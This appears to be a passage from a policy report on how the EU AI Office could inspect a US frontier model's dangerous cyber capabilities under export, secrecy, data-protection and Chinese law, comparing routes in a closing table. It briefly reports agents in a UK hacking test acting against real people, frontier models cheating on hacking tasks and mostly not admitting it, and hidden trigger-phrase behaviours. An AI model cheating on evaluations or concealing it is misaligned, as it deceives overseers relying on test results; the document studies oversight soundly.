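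An API does not help against an order like Lutnick's June letter, which covered access itself. It also sends the model's answers to Europe, including a working substation attack if an expert gets the model to write one. Tamarack could filter the answers, but the filter would hide what the expert wanted to see. A better arrangement is to have the model attack a simulated substation inside a sealed system in California and send Brussels only the outcome, the number of steps and the time taken. The experts could then ask for particular passages of the model's output, and Tamarack would check only those for controlled technology.

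Rate limits can make testing through an API too slow to be useful. An evaluation with 200 hacking tasks, ten attempts per task and 500 API calls per attempt needs a million calls. That takes more than eleven days at 60 calls a minute, but little more than one day at 600. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity when it demands access.

The developer's government may also worry about how safely the tester runs its tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reviewed their design. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests. A government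 institute with three years' experience had this problem, so before Tamarack gives the AI Office a login to a model without refusals, BIS could fairly ask how the office isolates its tests.

### Flying the inspectors to California

Export law still applies to controlled material when foreign experts travel to see it. Showing a German expert the controlled lines of the substation transcript in San Francisco is a deemed export, so Tamarack needs the same authorisation as it would to email those lines to Germany.

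A visit can still be worthwhile because most of Tamarack's file needs no licence for a European reader. Tamarack may prefer to show details of its unfixed security weakness in its own office, where nobody can forward them. The company could also demonstrate Tamarack 3 breaking into a simulated substation. The experts would see how long it took and how often an engineer had to help, but not the attack code. BIS does not treat every viewing of an item as a release, so the demonstration would probably reveal no controlled technology. Alternatively, the Commission could send American citizens, who are not foreign persons.

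None of this helps with classified information, because the secrecy laws require the reader to be authorised, even if they read it in California. A compulsory inspection would also be difficult, because states may not normally exercise official powers on each other's territory without consent. Commission officials would need an invitation from Tamarack, and the US government would probably have to at least tolerate the inspection.

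Under the Code's hardware option, Tamarack ships a locked computer containing the model to Brussels. The experts use it without an internet connection, so they can be confident that the company isn't recording their tests. But sending the weights out of the United States is an export, even if nobody in Brussels can copy them. The exemption for encrypted storage probably doesn't apply, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Tamarack could send the weights without a licence today because they are no longer on the control list, but it would need one under a letter like the one in June. It would also have to check the separate export rules on the computer's advanced chips.

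### Reading rooms and remote viewing

In a secure reading room, an inspector reads documents on a screen, cannot copy them, and leaves with notes that the developer may have checked. The Commission can already use this method when it shows a company's outside lawyers and experts the evidence in a case, by requiring them to read some or all of it on the Commission's premises.

A reading room prevents copying and onward sharing, but it rarely changes whether a disclosure is lawful. If the room is in Brussels, Tamarack has exported the documents to Belgium. If it is in San Francisco, the deemed export rule applies, and an inspector who flies home with notes that repeat controlled technology makes a second export. The room is legally useful mainly as a licence condition, because BIS might let an inspector read documents when it would refuse to let them have a copy.

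The result is similar in Hangzhou, but for a different reason. Article 36 forbids "providing" data to a foreign authority, and a company can provide data by showing it on a screen. A Chinese developer would probably still need approval, although officials might give it more readily for a reading room, since the American audit inspectors read Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong.

A regulator could also view the documents from home over a secure connection, but data law, like export law, can restrict remote access even when the file stays where it is. If a Californian official in Sacramento opens the Lyon customer's conversations on Tamarack's server in Dublin, Tamarack has made personal data available in a third country, although the file never leaves Ireland. The EDPB's guidelines on transfers treat remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer when a company gives it to a separate organisation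 there. An employee who opens the company's own data on a business trip is not a separate organisation, so a Dublin engineer could read the conversations from a hotel in Sacramento even though the official could not.

If the official flew to Dublin and read the conversations there, Tamarack would have a stronger argument that no transfer took place. That argument could still fail, because the official would be reading them for an agency in California and would take home any notes that named the customer. Tamarack would also still need a legal basis for the disclosure.

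### Tests and summaries by someone else

The regulator can write a test and let the developer run it. The UK institute's free evaluation software, Inspect, makes this practical. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. The Commission could send Tamarack a test written for Inspect, and Tamarack's engineers would run it unchanged on their own servers. Tamarack would send back only the scores and the extracts that it may lawfully export.

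Because the developer tests its own model, it could cheat. The Commission could make this harder by sending the tasks on the day of the test, choosing which transcripts to examine only after the run, and having an American expert watch.

Models can also cheat on the tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the UK institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A good score might therefore mean that a model found the answers rather than the flaw, and a table of scores would not show which.

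A handful of transcripts may also reveal little. Suppose Tamarack 3 succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts at the hardest task. If the AI Office gets five random transcripts of that task, there is a 90 percent chance that all five show failures. With 100 transcripts, the chance that all of them show failures falls to about 13 percent. The Code separately requires the developer to hand over the most informative transcripts, but this only partly solves the problem, because the developer picks them and they are the most likely to contain controlled information.

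For classified subjects, Tamarack can use a stand-in test. The Code's Measure 3.2 lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of evaluation methods, so the AI Office has no reason to treat one as an evasion. A stand-in test avoids secrecy law but may still fall under export law. An attack on an invented control program is useless against a real substation, which helps Tamarack argue that the attack is not an item on an export control list, but its techniques might work elsewhere.

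An outside evaluator could also read the material that the AI Office is not allowed to see and write a summary for the office. For the substation transcript, the evaluator would be an American with a security clearance and the agency's permission. They could report how many attempts the model needed, whether a person helped and whether Tamarack's own account is fair. The summary must leave out the controlled lines, and the agency would have to review it if any of the material is classified. Measure 7.3 already allows outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had, so letting them send such a summary directly would be a small extension.

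The AI Office would then be relying on a judgement it cannot check. It could ask for two evaluators working separately, and choose at least one of them itself.

### Getting a licence before release

An export licence is a more conventional option that lets the AI Office read the controlled passage in Brussels. BIS licences normally last four years. If Tamarack describes the kinds of content it expects to send, such as transcripts of simulated attacks on industrial software, one licence might cover several models and their updated reports. The company would have to apply before it knew exactly what the tests would show, so the description would need to be somewhat broad.

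Tamarack should show the Commission a draft of any licence conditions BIS proposes, especially those on logging, before accepting them. A BIS licence does not lift the restrictions on sharing classified information, European personal data or records in China.

### The EU's plans for access and testing

In July 2026 the European Commission responded to the spring's difficulties with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. In the plan, the Commission complains that decisions about access to the best models are often opaque and made abroad, and it sets out three measures relevant to inspections.

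One option is an EU evaluation capacity, planned for 2027, which would test models for systemic risks and support the AI Office's work. Most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. European evaluators would depend less on the US government, but they would be foreign persons under US export law. An American evaluator would therefore be more useful to the AI Office for the few controlled passages.

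The plan also provides for a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how developers should give European organisations access to models capable of advanced hacking. It will propose criteria for who qualifies for access and how they must protect it, and should include measures in case a foreign authority cuts off access. It will not impose new duties on developers.

ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to open a secure testing platform in the same period. Participants will bring their own access keys, so the platform won't give anyone access to a model they couldn't already use. It is meant to test how well models help defenders, and the Commission expressly says it is not for checking compliance with the AI Act. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access. That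 seems fair, and the AI Office's strongest means of access is still Article 92.

### Testing by several governments

The UK has gone furthest in negotiating access to models. Its institute has no power to demand a model, yet it tested Mythos months before ENISA could. This arrangement proved fragile in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models on 22 September, but the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies". No export order or other legal ban is known to have been involved. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

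The same two governments had worked together well in July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, which the British institute and CAISI published a week after the model's release. On a simulated company network where an attacker needed 32 steps to gain full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved on about twenty.

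The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. A regulator can learn a great deal about relative danger from such a comparison without seeing any attack code. It would be a good format for a joint test by CAISI and the AI Office, with CAISI keeping the controlled transcripts and both publishing the scores.

Nobody has agreed to such a test. The AI Office takes part in an international network of testing institutes, which the British institute coordinates, but the network develops common methods and does not give its members access to models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, based on a planned agreement between the US and the EU to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules. A formal arrangement negotiated in that group might let Tamarack use License Exception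 GOV.

The most recent international promise is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. A developer that already lets the US government test first could therefore continue to do so without breaking the promise. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could spare smaller regulators from asking for material they don't need.

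The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, including the UK, France, Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two governments whose permission matters most have therefore made no commitment under the declaration, which does not authorise any export.

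### Questions that need the weights or the full transcripts

Testers with an API can find out whether a model can write malicious code, how often it refuses and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. But they can't measure how much retraining it would take to remove the safeguards permanently, which matters if someone steals the weights. They would also struggle to detect a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret phrase. To answer these questions, testers have to change the model or measure what happens inside it.

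The experts can do this without their own copy of the model by sending their programs to Tamarack's servers, running them on the weights there and taking back the results. The measurements would reveal some of the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's layers, but much less than the forty-page description does. The Commission needs a copy in Brussels only if it doesn't trust Tamarack to run the right model or to let the experts work without interference.

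Full transcripts help explain a test result by showing whether a failure was a near miss, whether the model succeeded without cheating, and how much a tester helped. A trusted American reader could answer most of these questions for the AI Office. The Commission would need the transcripts themselves more if it wanted to fine Tamarack for misjudging the risk, because the company would dispute a summary and a court would want to see the evidence.

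To learn what Tamarack's managers knew at release, the Commission needs their records rather than a test of the model. Those records are seldom controlled unless they repeat technical or classified details.

The table compares the routes as of early December 2026, assuming Tamarack has received no is-informed letter. The GDPR column concerns an American authority that wants to see European users' data. The last column assumes that Tamarack is based in Hangzhou and that the AI Office counts as a law enforcement authority.

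| Route | What crosses the border | US export law | US secrecy law | GDPR | China's Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Prompts and answers | Avoided on BIS's older view, except for controlled answers | Avoided unless an answer contains nuclear secrets | Avoided with invented prompts | Probably avoided, as the answers are new |
| Visit to the developer | What inspectors remember and write down | Not avoided for controlled technology; a demonstration may be | Not avoided | Arguable for a visit to Dublin | Probably not avoided for stored records |
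| Developer's hardware, sent abroad | The weights, on a locked machine | An export, but unlisted weights need no licence | Rarely relevant | Relevant if the model memorised personal data | Not avoided for unpublished weights |
| Reading room | Notes | Not avoided | Not avoided | Arguable in Dublin; remote viewing is a transfer | Probably not avoided |
| Test run by the developer | Scores and permitted extracts | Avoided for scores | Avoided if no agency supplied the test | Avoided with invented prompts | Not avoided for stored results |
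| Stand-in test | A full transcript of the substitute | Possibly not avoided for attack code | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided for stored results |
| Summary by a cleared third party | The summary | Avoided if an American reads the original and omits controlled details | Avoided if the agency agrees and reviews the text | Helps if the reader is in the EU and removes identities | Not avoided if the reader acts for the AI Office |
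| Export licence | The document itself | Satisfied | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Agreement between governments | Whatever the agreement allows | Can be satisfied | Can be satisfied | Can be satisfied with enough protection for individuals | Can be satisfied if Beijing approves |
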